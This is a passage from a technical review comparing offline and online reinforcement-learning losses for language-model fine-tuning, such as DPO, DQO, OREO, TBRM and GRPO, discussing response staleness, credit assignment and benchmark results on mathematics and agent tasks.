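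Using a larger reward model to score fresh responses helped PPO mainly in mathematics. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's GSM8K score from 53.0 to 58.0, but raised its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

This comparison is fairer than the programming tests, and a better guide for a team choosing a method to use with its preference dataset. But PPO also has a separate reward model, a value network and a different loss, so the effect of fresh responses alone could be larger or smaller than 0.7 points.

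### Changing only the age of the responses

To isolate the effect of fresh responses, an experiment would have to vary only the age of the responses. It would need the same loss, starting model, prompts, reference model, source of labels, and number of responses and updates. Two studies come close to doing this.

Tang and colleagues trained models of 770 million parameters with the IPO loss, which works on preference pairs from any source. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges to label the stored pairs. For online training, they trained a smaller preference model on those pairs and used it to label the policy's new responses. The offline runs therefore had more accurate labels. Tang and colleagues also searched over learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline runs, but used a single setting for all online training.

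Online training still did better than offline training on all four datasets. Its policies generally performed better at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their best results were also higher.

In the most informative test, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run in order. Offline training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since each update is the same. They then shuffled the pairs, keeping the responses and labels unchanged, and trained again. Most of the advantage over ordinary offline training disappeared, except on the Chatbot Arena data. After shuffling, an early update may use responses that the policy would not write until much later, and a late update may use responses that it no longer writes. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance.

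Shuffling could also hurt by moving the poor responses from early in training to the end. To check this, the researchers trained offline on responses from the final online policy, which were much better than anything the starting model wrote. The resulting model was only slightly better than the starting model. Offline training did help when the responses were similar to the starting model's own, so in these experiments the responses' similarity to the policy's own mattered more than their quality.

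*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* studies the range between fully offline and fully online training. It kept the DPO loss and varied how often the model that generates responses received the policy's latest weights. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An answer check labelled responses to mathematics problems, and a reward model labelled responses to ordinary user requests. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test ordinary requests, with versions of GPT-4 as judges.

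| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, generator never updated | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every update | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, fresh data mattered more than the choice of loss. Updating the model that generates the responses raised DPO's score by about 5 points, while online DPO and GRPO differed by 0.6, which is within the margin of error. Refreshing that model every 100 training updates worked as well as refreshing it after every one. Ordinary requests needed more frequent refreshes. Refreshing every 100 updates made training unstable, and refreshing every 10 lost more than half of online training's gain on Arena-Hard.

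This experiment still has one confound, because in some runs the researchers updated the reference model along with the generator, which let the policy move further from its starting point. Without these updates, online DPO on mathematics risked collapsing into very short responses. Some of the gain may therefore come from updating the reference model, as it did for PPO on APPS.

Fresh responses also seem to help with an even simpler loss. To make a model reason more briefly, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, sample responses from the current policy, keep those that are correct and under a length limit, and train the model to imitate them. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's average response fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 59.0 to 59.9 per cent. Zhao and colleagues attribute the method's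 success mainly to its use of the current policy's responses. However, the task was to shorten correct reasoning, which is easier than learning to solve new problems.

### Responses that are a few updates old

In asynchronous systems, a response can become old enough to harm training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes tests in which the model trained only on responses below an age limit, and raising the limit slowed early learning. Responses age both while the system is generating them and while they wait in the training queue, so a system has to control both delays.

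Limiting the age of responses by counting updates isn't enough, because one large update can change the policy more than several small ones. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes, using ordinary GRPO with no extra correction for old data. The table gives their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to solve MATH problems.

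| Updates between refreshes | Highest stable learning rate tested | Lowest rate that collapsed | Updates before that collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 |
| 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 160 |
| 32 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 320 |

The stability limit depends roughly on the product of the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes, so doubling the interval means halving the learning rate. A smaller reduction may only delay the collapse. With 32 updates between refreshes, halving the rate from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁷ delayed it from update 160 to update 320. At 0.8 × 10⁻⁷, training stayed stable for about 1,400 updates. Rewards can rise for a long time before an unstable run collapses, so a short test may make a bad setting look good.

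This also makes results from different studies hard to compare. Collecting fresh responses every 100 updates worked for DPO on mathematics but would probably have ruined these GRPO runs at most of the learning rates tested, though the two losses respond differently to old data.

Correcting for an older policy with probability ratios can make updates noisy. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that ratios for whole responses can become very large as the data age, and that clipping them reduces the noise but introduces a bias. Another solution is to keep the data fresher. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes training with PipelineRL, a system that sends new weights to the generators without pausing them, so a long response may begin with one version of the policy and end with a later one.

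With a suitable method, training on somewhat old responses can work better than training on nearly fresh ones. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) introduces a method that uses one response per prompt and no critic. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with access to a Python tool, it scored 6.8 points higher than GRPO after the same number of responses, although its responses were about eight updates old and GRPO's were about one. GRPO had two sharp drops during training, so its lower score probably reflects instability rather than any harm from fresh data.

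### Losses designed for old responses

Ritter and colleagues went further with OAPL, which doesn't use probability ratios to correct for old data. It defines each response's target relative to the model that generated the response, so the target stays the same however many updates the current model has had since.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on competition mathematics with OAPL and with GRPO. OAPL's generator was refreshed every 50 updates, while GRPO's data were never more than one update old. Averaged over three runs, OAPL scored higher on all three competition benchmarks. GRPO's responses became less varied during training, but OAPL's did not, and OAPL usually kept its lead when the models had more attempts at each problem. OAPL also learned stably with 100 updates between refreshes. In the programming experiment, each round lasted about 400 updates or more.

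So training a reasoning model doesn't require responses from the current policy. The experiment doesn't show that old responses are as good as new ones, since OAPL and GRPO have different losses and OAPL might have done better with fresher data. OAPL's programming run also used stored data in rounds, yet it matched a model trained online, so sampling in rounds can't fully explain iterated DPO's poor results on code.

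OAPL's success depends on using different values of β for the estimate of V and the weight of the log-ratio, although its derivation uses the same β for both. Ritter and colleagues tried 1 and 5 for the estimate and 0.01 and 0.001 for the weight. If two of eight responses are correct, V is 0.357 with a β of 1 and 0.986 with a β of 0.01. With the smaller β, the reward of a correct response is barely above V, so nearly all of the training signal comes from lowering the probability of wrong responses.

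Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, explain why the change helps. They prove that with a single β, estimating V from a small group of responses pushes the policy towards a more extreme target than the optimal policy. Using a larger β to estimate V makes the target more cautious.

Their own method keeps one β and gives each response the advantage

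A = r − group mean + β.

Adding β raises every response's target, but the probabilities still have to add up to 1, so the policy can't reach all the targets at once. At the best compromise, the ratio ρ of a response's new probability to its old one satisfies

ln ρ + τρ = A/β,

where τ is a positive number, the same for every response to the prompt, that makes the probabilities add up. The shortfall from the target is τρ, so it is largest for the responses whose probabilities rise most.

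Suppose a quarter of the older policy's responses to a problem are correct, β is 0.1 and the groups are large. The optimal policy for the usual objective would answer correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent for the cautious version. This caution helps with old data, because a few successful responses in a small sample can otherwise dominate the policy.

Sakhi and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with responses from a model 32, 128 or 256 updates behind the one being trained. The cautious version remained stable and reached higher rewards, while OAPL either lost variety or became erratic. They ran OAPL with a single β, as in the original derivation, so their results support the explanation but don't show that the two-β version fails at the same lags.

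### Training on a single stored set

*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* makes the strongest recent case for purely offline training. Its developers started with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They selected 6,068 hard problems, sampled eight responses to each and dropped the problems where all eight were right or all eight were wrong. They also removed very long correct responses, which left 14,512 correct and 15,703 wrong ones. They then trained the model for 800 updates, about 3.4 passes over the data, without generating new responses.

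The loss raises the geometric mean of the token probabilities in correct responses and lowers it in wrong ones. Each response's gradient is scaled by this mean, so it shrinks as a wrong response becomes unlikely. DPO has no similar safeguard when it already ranks a pair correctly but both responses are losing probability.

Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 85.7 to 90.9 per cent, and on AIME 2025 from 84.2 to 85.6. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the gains amount to about 1.6 problems and 0.4 of a problem. Responses also became much longer, from about 26,000 to 40,000 tokens on AIME 2025. The model improved without fresh data, but it had generated the stored responses itself, so they matched its own writing when training began.

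It is less clear whether responses written by people or other models work as well. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), a study of offline training for code, argues that human-written programs are effectively on-policy because language models learned from human text in pretraining. But DPO collapsed on the programs supplied with CodeContests despite the model's pretraining on human code, which casts doubt on that argument. However, the Olmo 3 developers improved their model with DPO on pairs written entirely by two Qwen models. Data from another source can evidently work, but whether it does depends on the loss and on how the two responses in a pair differ.

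*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* reports no online run with the same loss. A direct test would use the same problems and the same number of responses, but generate new responses from the latest policy every 100 updates. The same test would work for DRO and DQO. To find out why PPO beats or loses to either one, researchers would need to train the offline method on fresh responses as well as stored ones. If its score then matched PPO's, the original difference would have come from the data rather than the loss.

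## How offline Q-learning did against DPO and DRO on multi-step tasks

The main tests of DQO and OREO kept the source of the data nearly constant across methods. The starting model wrote the responses, a program checked the results, and each method trained on the same stored set or a selection from it. No method sampled new responses during training, so the differences in scores come from the losses and the settings.

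### Scores on mathematics problems

Ji and colleagues trained three models of about 7 billion parameters with DQO. To make the strongest one, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 4,096 long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger reasoning model. They then sampled 20 of its responses to each of 8,919 olympiad-level problems and trained it on the responses. In the table, "greedy" means the model always chose the most likely next token, and "sampled" means it chose tokens at random, favouring likely ones.

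| Training | MATH, greedy | MATH, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | AIME 2024, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 48.8 | 76.6 | 14.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 71.4 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 23.1 |
| DPO | 68.2 | 53.1 | 82.0 | 17.4 |
| KTO | 61.3 | 49.7 | 78.6 | 15.6 |
| DRO | 66.9 | 55.4 | 79.9 | 17.0 |
| DQO | 74.2 | 67.3 | 83.0 | 25.3 |

DQO scored highest on every test. It beat DRO by 7.3 points on MATH with greedy decoding, and that comparison is fairly well matched because both methods used the same β, the same policy learning rate and one pass over the same responses.

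Rejection sampling came closest to DQO, although it has no value function and learns nothing from failed solutions. It raised the greedy MATH score by 12.8 points, compared with 15.7 for DQO, so imitating correct solutions achieved about 82 per cent of DQO's gain. For sampled responses, the share was 93 per cent. Some of the improvement may not reflect better mathematics, because imitating correct solutions also teaches the model to finish within the 4,096-token limit. Some of this model's long solutions reached that limit, and a solution cut off before its final answer usually counts as wrong.

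The other two models trained on their own responses to GSM8K and MATH problems. These scores are all greedy:

| Training | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH | Qwen2, GSM8K | Qwen2, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 17.0 | 76.2 | 53.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 53.6 | 21.7 | 84.2 | 57.5 |
| DPO | 63.5 | 23.2 | 85.4 | 58.7 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 18.6 | 86.4 | 58.8 |
| DRO | 62.9 | 24.6 | 86.7 | 58.5 |
| DQO | 64.5 | 24.9 | 88.0 | 59.1 |

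Imitation helped much less on Gemma, where rejection sampling achieved 56 per cent of DQO's gain on GSM8K, compared with 96 per cent for DPO and 94 per cent for DRO. On MATH, DQO led DRO by 0.3 points, or 17 problems out of 5,000. The methods were also close on Qwen2, where DPO beat DQO on GSM8K by 85.7 per cent to 85.1 per cent with sampled responses. Some Qwen2 results differ between the paper's text and its table. DQO's sampled score on MATH, for example, is 49.36 per cent in one and 56.23 per cent in the other.

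No single baseline matched DQO on all three models, which counts in its favour. But the methods were not tuned equally. DQO and DRO each had up to 30 combinations of settings to choose from, DPO had six, and KTO reused DPO's settings. The reported margins of error come from sampling one trained model several times, so they don't measure how much the scores would change with a second training run.

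Wang and colleagues tested OREO on a smaller Qwen model and on DeepSeekMath. They also implemented DQO themselves, as its code was not public, and trained it on the same data as OREO.

| Training | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 |
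| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 |
| DQO, reimplemented | 75.1 | 49.4 | – | – |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 |

OREO beat the best older method in every column by 2.0 to 2.4 points. Imitation contributed less here, especially on DeepSeekMath, where rejection sampling added only 0.4 points on MATH. That model's developers had already fine-tuned it on 776,000 examples, so training it on its own correct solutions probably added little. The baselines' learning rates may also have been too low. OREO's policy learning rate was ten times DPO's and at least 50 times KTO's, and Wang and colleagues describe no search for better baseline settings.

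The reimplemented DQO barely beat DPO on MATH and lost to rejection sampling, although Ji and colleagues' version had beaten rejection sampling on all three of their models. OREO and DQO are almost the same method, so the 3.1-point gap between them on MATH probably comes from details such as the importance weights, the extra KL penalty and the tuning. That gap is larger than DQO's lead over its closest rival in any of Ji and colleagues' comparisons, so a lead of one or two points may depend on who implemented the methods.

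### Full returns, importance weights and step scores

Ji and colleagues also changed parts of DQO one at a time on Gemma. The scores are greedy, with DRO included for comparison.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| DQO, λ = 1 | 64.5 | 24.9 |
| DQO, λ = 0.95 | 60.2 | 22.6 |
| DQO, no importance weights in the value loss | 63.5 | 22.3 |
| DQO, no importance weights in the policy loss | 56.0 to 58.7 | 20.8 to 22.0 |
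| DQO with step scores | 65.0 | 25.2 |
| DRO | 62.9 | 24.6 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 reduced DQO's GSM8K score by 4.3 points. At λ = 1, each token's target uses the response's full observed reward, and the value network only supplies a forecast to compare with it. At λ = 0.95, the reward's weight falls to about 0.006 for a token 100 places before the end, and the value network's own forecasts make up nearly all of the target. DQO's success therefore did not come from passing value estimates back from each token to the one before it, as ordinary Q-learning does. Clavier and colleagues likewise found that a version of ShiQ with only the one-step equation failed to carry the final reward back through a response.

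The drop at λ = 0.95 may exaggerate the effect. In Ji and colleagues' printed formula for λ below 1, the weights don't add up to 1 near the end of a response. Ten tokens from the end, they total 0.40. If the code follows the formula, the targets there were much too low.

The importance weights made a bigger difference. Without them in the policy loss, DQO scored 4 to 7 points below DRO on GSM8K, even though DRO doesn't use them either. So estimating a value for every token was not enough to beat a whole-response method.

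The weights may help by favouring correct solutions. If a failed response reaches a log-ratio of −5, its weight falls to 0.007, while a correct response's weight can rise to 2.7. Correct solutions then dominate the loss, and DQO becomes more like rejection sampling. Training DRO with the same weights would show how much of DQO's lead comes from its token values, but Ji and colleagues don't report doing this.

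Step scores added 0.5 points on GSM8K, or seven problems, and 0.3 on MATH. With sampled responses, the MATH score fell slightly. The gains were small given the millions of extra completions, although better step labels might help more.

### Tokens, steps and whole responses

Comparing OREO's variants tests token-level training more directly. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues got lower scores when they applied the policy loss once per response instead of at every token. Treating each reasoning step as one action worked about as well as treating each token as one, and slightly better on GSM8K. They suggest this may be because value estimates for single tokens are noisy.

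The whole-response variant used an extra KL penalty 30 times as strong as the standard version's. Wang and colleagues chose that strength because it worked best of the three they tried, but it was also the highest, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap.

Clavier and colleagues found no such gap with ShiQ. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, the whole-response version earned about as much reward as the token-level one. The results may conflict because the tasks differ. One wrong token can ruin a calculation, whereas the score of a chat response usually depends on qualities of the whole text, such as tone.

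In the same dialogue tests, ShiQ did about as well as Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG), although CoPG compares two scored responses to the same prompt and ShiQ uses each response separately. DPO and DRO earned less reward, although on UltraFeedback DPO earned about as much as ShiQ while moving much further from the reference model. The DRO result is weak evidence about the method that Richemond and colleagues tested, because Clavier and colleagues' version had no value network. All the scores also came from a learned reward model, on 128 prompts at a time.

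### Household tasks and tool calls

Offline Q-learning should suit tasks with many separate actions. Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household chores. The model reads a description of a room, writes its reasoning and a command such as "go to desk 1", and then reads what happened. It has 40 steps to finish each task. The researchers first gave the model supervised training on 3,119 expert runs with added reasoning. They then had it attempt each training task five times and stored these attempts as the data for offline training.

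| Training | Unfamiliar environments (134 tasks) | Familiar environments (140 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67.2% | 62.9% |
| Rejection sampling | 68.7% | 79.3% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 64.3% |
| OREO | 79.1% | 80.7% |

In unfamiliar environments, OREO completed 106 tasks and DPO completed 93. That difference is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In familiar environments, OREO completed only two more tasks than rejection sampling. OREO made three passes over its data, while DPO and rejection sampling made one.

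Wang and colleagues say OREO generalises better because it learns from failed attempts. DPO also learns from failures but gained little in either setting, so learning from failures can't be the whole explanation. Credit assignment or the extra passes might also explain the difference.

Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software functions over several turns and a program checks the results. ShiQ earned more reward than multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG, but the test set had only 40 items, so each was worth 2.5 percentage points. A version of ShiQ with one error term per turn did as well as the token-level version. Clavier and colleagues saw no reason to expect a difference, since rewards came once per turn. This fits OREO's result for reasoning steps, where a method may need to locate the right step or turn but not the exact token.

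The ShiQ paper also includes a toy problem on a five-by-five grid, with a reward of 4 partway and 3 at the goal. Only ShiQ consistently collected both. When the entire reward of 7 was at the goal, DPO and CoPG reached it too.

### Uses for the learned values

The papers on DQO and OREO print examples in which the value network reacts to mistakes. In one example from the DQO paper, Gemma is asked to count three people's baseball cards and writes a wrong equation in its fifth segment. The estimated value stays between 0.60 and 0.80 before the mistake, drops to 0.10 at the mistake, and later rises to 0.47, although the solution is still wrong. These examples come from the training set, so the network had already been trained on how each response ended.

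Wang and colleagues compared OREO's value network with the values implied by the policy's log-ratios. After one incorrect step, the network's estimate fell from 0.816 to 0.385, while the policy's implied value changed much less. The two would agree if training had fully solved the soft Bellman equation. Wang and colleagues suggest a language model's output layer limits what the policy can express. Short training could also explain the gap, because at β = 0.03 a fall of that size requires the policy to make the step about 1.7 million times less likely.

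A value network that reacts to mistakes can guide generation. In Wang and colleagues' largest search, the system keeps seven partial solutions, generates seven possible next steps for each and continues from the seven with the highest values. Compared with greedy generation, this raised accuracy by a relative 11.4 per cent on GSM8K (from 77.3 to 86.1) and a relative 17.9 per cent on 500 MATH problems. The search generates far more text than greedy generation, and a majority vote among many sampled solutions would be a tougher baseline. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, suggests that OREO's value network could also help produce data for further rounds of training.

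Another approach is to finish training the value network before training the policy. In DQO and OREO, the two train together, so each one's targets move as the other changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, avoid this with Direct Advantage Policy Optimization, which shares the abbreviation DAPO with the unrelated variant of GRPO. Training goes as follows:

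1. The starting model writes 128 solutions to each problem, and the researchers keep six, with a balance of right and wrong ones.
2. The model completes each solution 16 times from the end of every step.
3. A critic learns to predict the share of completions that succeed.
4. The policy learns from several alternative next steps at each point, using the loss (A/β − ln(π/π_ref))².

Here A is the critic's value for a step minus the average for its alternatives. The method skips points where the best and worst alternatives differ by less than 0.1, since errors in the critic could reverse their order.

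Training on 7,500 MATH problems raised the MATH score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 49.4 to 53.6 per cent, and that of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 82.9 to 84.7. Three models already trained with reinforcement learning gained 1.0 to 1.7 points. Results on other tests were mixed. Llama lost 2.9 points on Minerva Math, a set of problems from outside the training data, but gained 9.2 on the programming benchmark MBPP+ after separate training on code.

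Liu and colleagues showed that training on step values can still improve a 72-billion-parameter model. But they compared each model only with itself before training, so rejection sampling or DPO might have done as well with the same data. They also sampled 960,000 solutions, not counting the completions, which is more than six times as many as DQO used for MATH. Every mathematics critic started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was much better at mathematics than some of the policies it guided.

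### Longer tasks and later tests

The DQO, OREO and ShiQ experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer and tasks that are short by current standards. DQO's long-reasoning model had a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, whereas the reasoning tasks in *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) had a limit of about 16,000. GSM8K no longer distinguishes good models from one another, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 95.8 per cent of its problems before Liu and colleagues trained the model further. The DQO and OREO tables also include no PPO or GRPO runs.

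According to *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, the best examples in a fixed dataset also generally limit what offline training can achieve. Wang and colleagues got past this limit by sampling a new dataset after each round. OREO kept improving over three rounds, while rejection sampling was levelling off by the third. Wang and colleagues suggest that each new policy makes new kinds of mistakes, which OREO can learn from but rejection sampling discards.

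Later work has tested other losses on stored data. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses Qwen3-4B-Base, and its baselines include DPO, KTO and RPO (a version of DPO that also trains the model to imitate the correct response).

*Replay, Don't Resample* covers longer tasks, including searches of up to eight turns. Models trained with GRPO averaged 41.0 with stored responses and 39.7 with newly sampled ones. In the online runs, the model learned to keep searching until it ran out of turns, which happened in 80–86 per cent of searches, up from 1–3 per cent. GRPO doesn't use token values, so the result supports only the use of stored data on long tasks.

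## Whether finding the faulty step requires a token-level method

Ji et al. and Wang et al. both attribute their methods' lead over DPO to credit assignment. A whole-response loss treats all the tokens in a response alike, so they argue that a model trained with it can't learn which ones were at fault.

DRO and GRPO push every token of a response in the same direction, whether the token is sound or faulty. But training uses many responses, and the pushes on any text they share add up.

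Suppose 20 attempts at a problem all start with the same correct step. Six then take a correct second step and reach the answer, and the other 14 make the same error and fail. The average reward is 0.3, so DRO's first update pushes each token up by 0.7 in a successful attempt and down by 0.3 in a failed one.

| Step | Calculation | Total push |
|---|---|---|
| Shared first step | 6 × 0.7 − 14 × 0.3 | 0 |
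| Correct second step | 6 × 0.7 | +4.2 |
| Faulty second step | −14 × 0.3 | −4.2 |

Over the 20 attempts, the update does not change the sound first step and assigns all the credit and blame to the second. DPO does the same within a single pair. If two responses begin identically, the log-ratios of the shared tokens cancel in the loss, so only the tokens after the responses diverge get a training signal.

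Real attempts rarely share exact wording, so the pushes cancel only if the network treats differently worded steps as similar. A small batch is also noisy. A single failed attempt lowers the sound first step by 0.3, whereas an accurate value network would give it zero every time. The better argument for token values is therefore that they reduce noise, so training needs fewer responses.

### Token-level credit inside DPO

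In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO without treating the response as one action. They start from the soft Bellman equation, solved for the reward of a single token:

r(s, a) = β ln(π_opt(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) + V(s) − V(s′).

Adding this up over a response cancels all the intermediate values and leaves

total reward = V(x) + β · (the sum of the log-ratios).

Two responses to the same prompt have the same V(x), so it cancels from the difference in total reward that the Bradley–Terry model uses. The result is the DPO loss, with each response's log-ratio written as a sum over tokens.

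By the same equation, each log-ratio multiplied by β equals r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), the token's advantage under the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding a term like V(s′) − V(s) to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A perfectly trained DPO model therefore contains an advantage for every token, even if annotators judged only whole responses. In the three-response example, the only reward comes with A's ending, but the opening a still has a log-ratio of 0.109 because it makes A possible.

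The data determine whether real training finds these advantages. Suppose the comparisons cover only A and C. One policy that fits them perfectly raises the probability of the opening *a* from 0.8 to 0.916 and leaves the probabilities of the two endings after it unchanged, which gives the opening all the credit for A's wins. Comparisons between A and B would correct this. A value network trained only on A and C would also give the ending no credit, because every stored response that begins with *a* succeeds and the network would learn a value of 1 after *a*.

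The experimental evidence for credit assignment in DPO is mostly qualitative. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. In the summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 dollars and the entry-level job to a management position. The model's log-ratios identified the altered words and changed little elsewhere. However, the paper gives only a few such examples, and a false salary is easier to spot than a flaw in a proof because the correct figure is in the post.

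They also tested whether the log-ratios could guide a search. In theory, searching for the most probable text under the optimal policy is equivalent to searching with the reward and value functions. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step raised win rates by 10 to 15 per cent compared with keeping only one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell.

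Wang and colleagues reply with cases in which a separate value network did better. In the case described earlier, the network's estimate fell much further at a wrong step than the log-ratios implied. But both methods ranked the correct alternative above the wrong step, which matters more than the size of the drop. In a harder problem from MATH, only the value network ranked the correct step higher.

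The MATH example is the better evidence for a separate network, but it is a single case. The log-ratios also seem to come from OREO's own policy rather than a model trained with DPO. A proper test would measure how often each method finds the first error in several hundred solutions with marked errors. Neither paper reports such a test.

### From token errors back to DRO's loss

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, started from token-level Q-learning and arrived at a whole-response loss. Their method, TBRM, treats the model's logits ℓ(s, a) as Q-values divided by β. As in ShiQ, v(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(ℓ) over all possible next tokens. The Bellman error for one token is

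ℓ(s, a) − r(s, a)/β − ln π_ref(a | s) − v(s′).

The classical method, Bellman residual minimisation, squares each token's error and then adds up the squares. TBRM adds up the errors first and squares the total. Since ℓ(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s), each token's error can also be written as

v(s) − v(s′) + ln(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) − r(s, a)/β.

When these are added up, every v except the prompt's cancels, which leaves

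v(x) + ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β.

Multiplying by −β gives r(x, y) − βv(x) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). This is DRO's error with V(x) = βv(x), so the two squared losses differ only by a constant factor. The whole-response version of ShiQ is also almost identical, except that it measures v relative to the reference model's v.

The label "token-level" can therefore describe how a loss was derived rather than what it computes. Yuan and colleagues present TBRM as a value-based alternative to whole-response methods such as DRO. DRO can work with one response per prompt because it trains a network to estimate V. They acknowledge this in a footnote, although they list DRO among the methods that need several responses. TBRM's practical advantage over DRO is that it doesn't need that network.

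### TBRM against PPO and GRPO

Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 competition problems, with 128 problems per step and responses of up to 2,048 tokens. They ran every method for the same number of training steps. The table shows average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per problem | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.8 | 25.8 |
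| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

TBRM led by about one point when both methods used the same number of responses, but the lead varied between benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 24.1 per cent with single-response TBRM and 25.4 with PPO. It scored 30.5 with four-response TBRM and 28.9 with GRPO.

TBRM's savings over PPO were clearer. With one response per problem, it used 33 per cent less GPU memory and 22.5 per cent less time than PPO on the 7-billion-parameter model. It was also 3.1 times as fast per step as GRPO, which had to generate four times as many responses. With four responses each, TBRM and GRPO used similar resources.

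A whole-response loss can match PPO's token-level advantages on competition mathematics, at least for models of this size and fairly short solutions. The experiments are much weaker evidence about offline training, because although Yuan and colleagues describe TBRM as fully off-policy, in their tests it sampled new responses from the current policy at every step.

Fresh responses also make the accuracy of the value estimate matter less. TBRM changes a response's log-probability in proportion to r − β ln(π/π_ref) − βv(x). This is the update from REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, with βv(x) as the baseline, so an inaccurate value only adds noise.

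βv(x) may not have been an accurate value. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.002. If a correct answer earns 1 and the reference model solves a problem half the time, the optimal value is 0.9986, so v would have to be about 499. A v of 12.3, as in the earlier ShiQ example, would give a value of only 0.025. Unless training made the logits extremely large, TBRM worked without learning the values in its derivation. A test on stored responses would show how much an inaccurate value matters.

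### Coverage of steps and whole responses

An older objection to whole-response losses concerns stored data. If a model has a small total error on responses from an old policy, the obvious way to bound its error on a new policy's responses is to use the ratio of each response's probabilities under the two policies. That ratio is a product over all the steps, so it can grow exponentially with the response's length.

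Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the bound can instead depend on how much the policies differ at each separate step. Yuan and colleagues simplified the proof and tightened the result. They show that the squared average of the total error under the new policy is at most the average squared total error in the stored data, multiplied by

1 + Σ χ²_h.

Here χ²_h measures how much the two policies differ in the states and actions they produce at step h.

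For example, suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and the state is just the step number. The old policy chooses at random, and the new one always takes the first action. The new policy's route is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as under the old policy. But each χ²_h is only 1, so the factor in the theorem is 21.

The stored routes make this possible because they combine every choice before step 10 with every choice after it. If the error in the first half varied a lot between routes, the error in the second half couldn't cancel it in every combination, and some total errors would be large. Small total errors therefore imply that the error in each half is nearly constant across routes.

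Text generation usually lacks this property. The state is everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. By the last token, the state includes the whole response, so the ratio for that one step equals the ratio for the whole response. Jia and colleagues point this out about their bound for DPO, and the same reasoning applies to TBRM's theorem. If the state in the example recorded all the earlier actions, the factor would rise from 21 to about 2.1 million.

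The theorem is therefore most useful for tasks such as robotics, where different routes can lead to the same position. A language model may approximate this if it treats two derivations alike once they reach the same intermediate result, but the theorem doesn't assume that it will. Token-level losses have the same problem, so this theory gives neither kind of loss a clear advantage for ordinary text.

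### When a final score is enough

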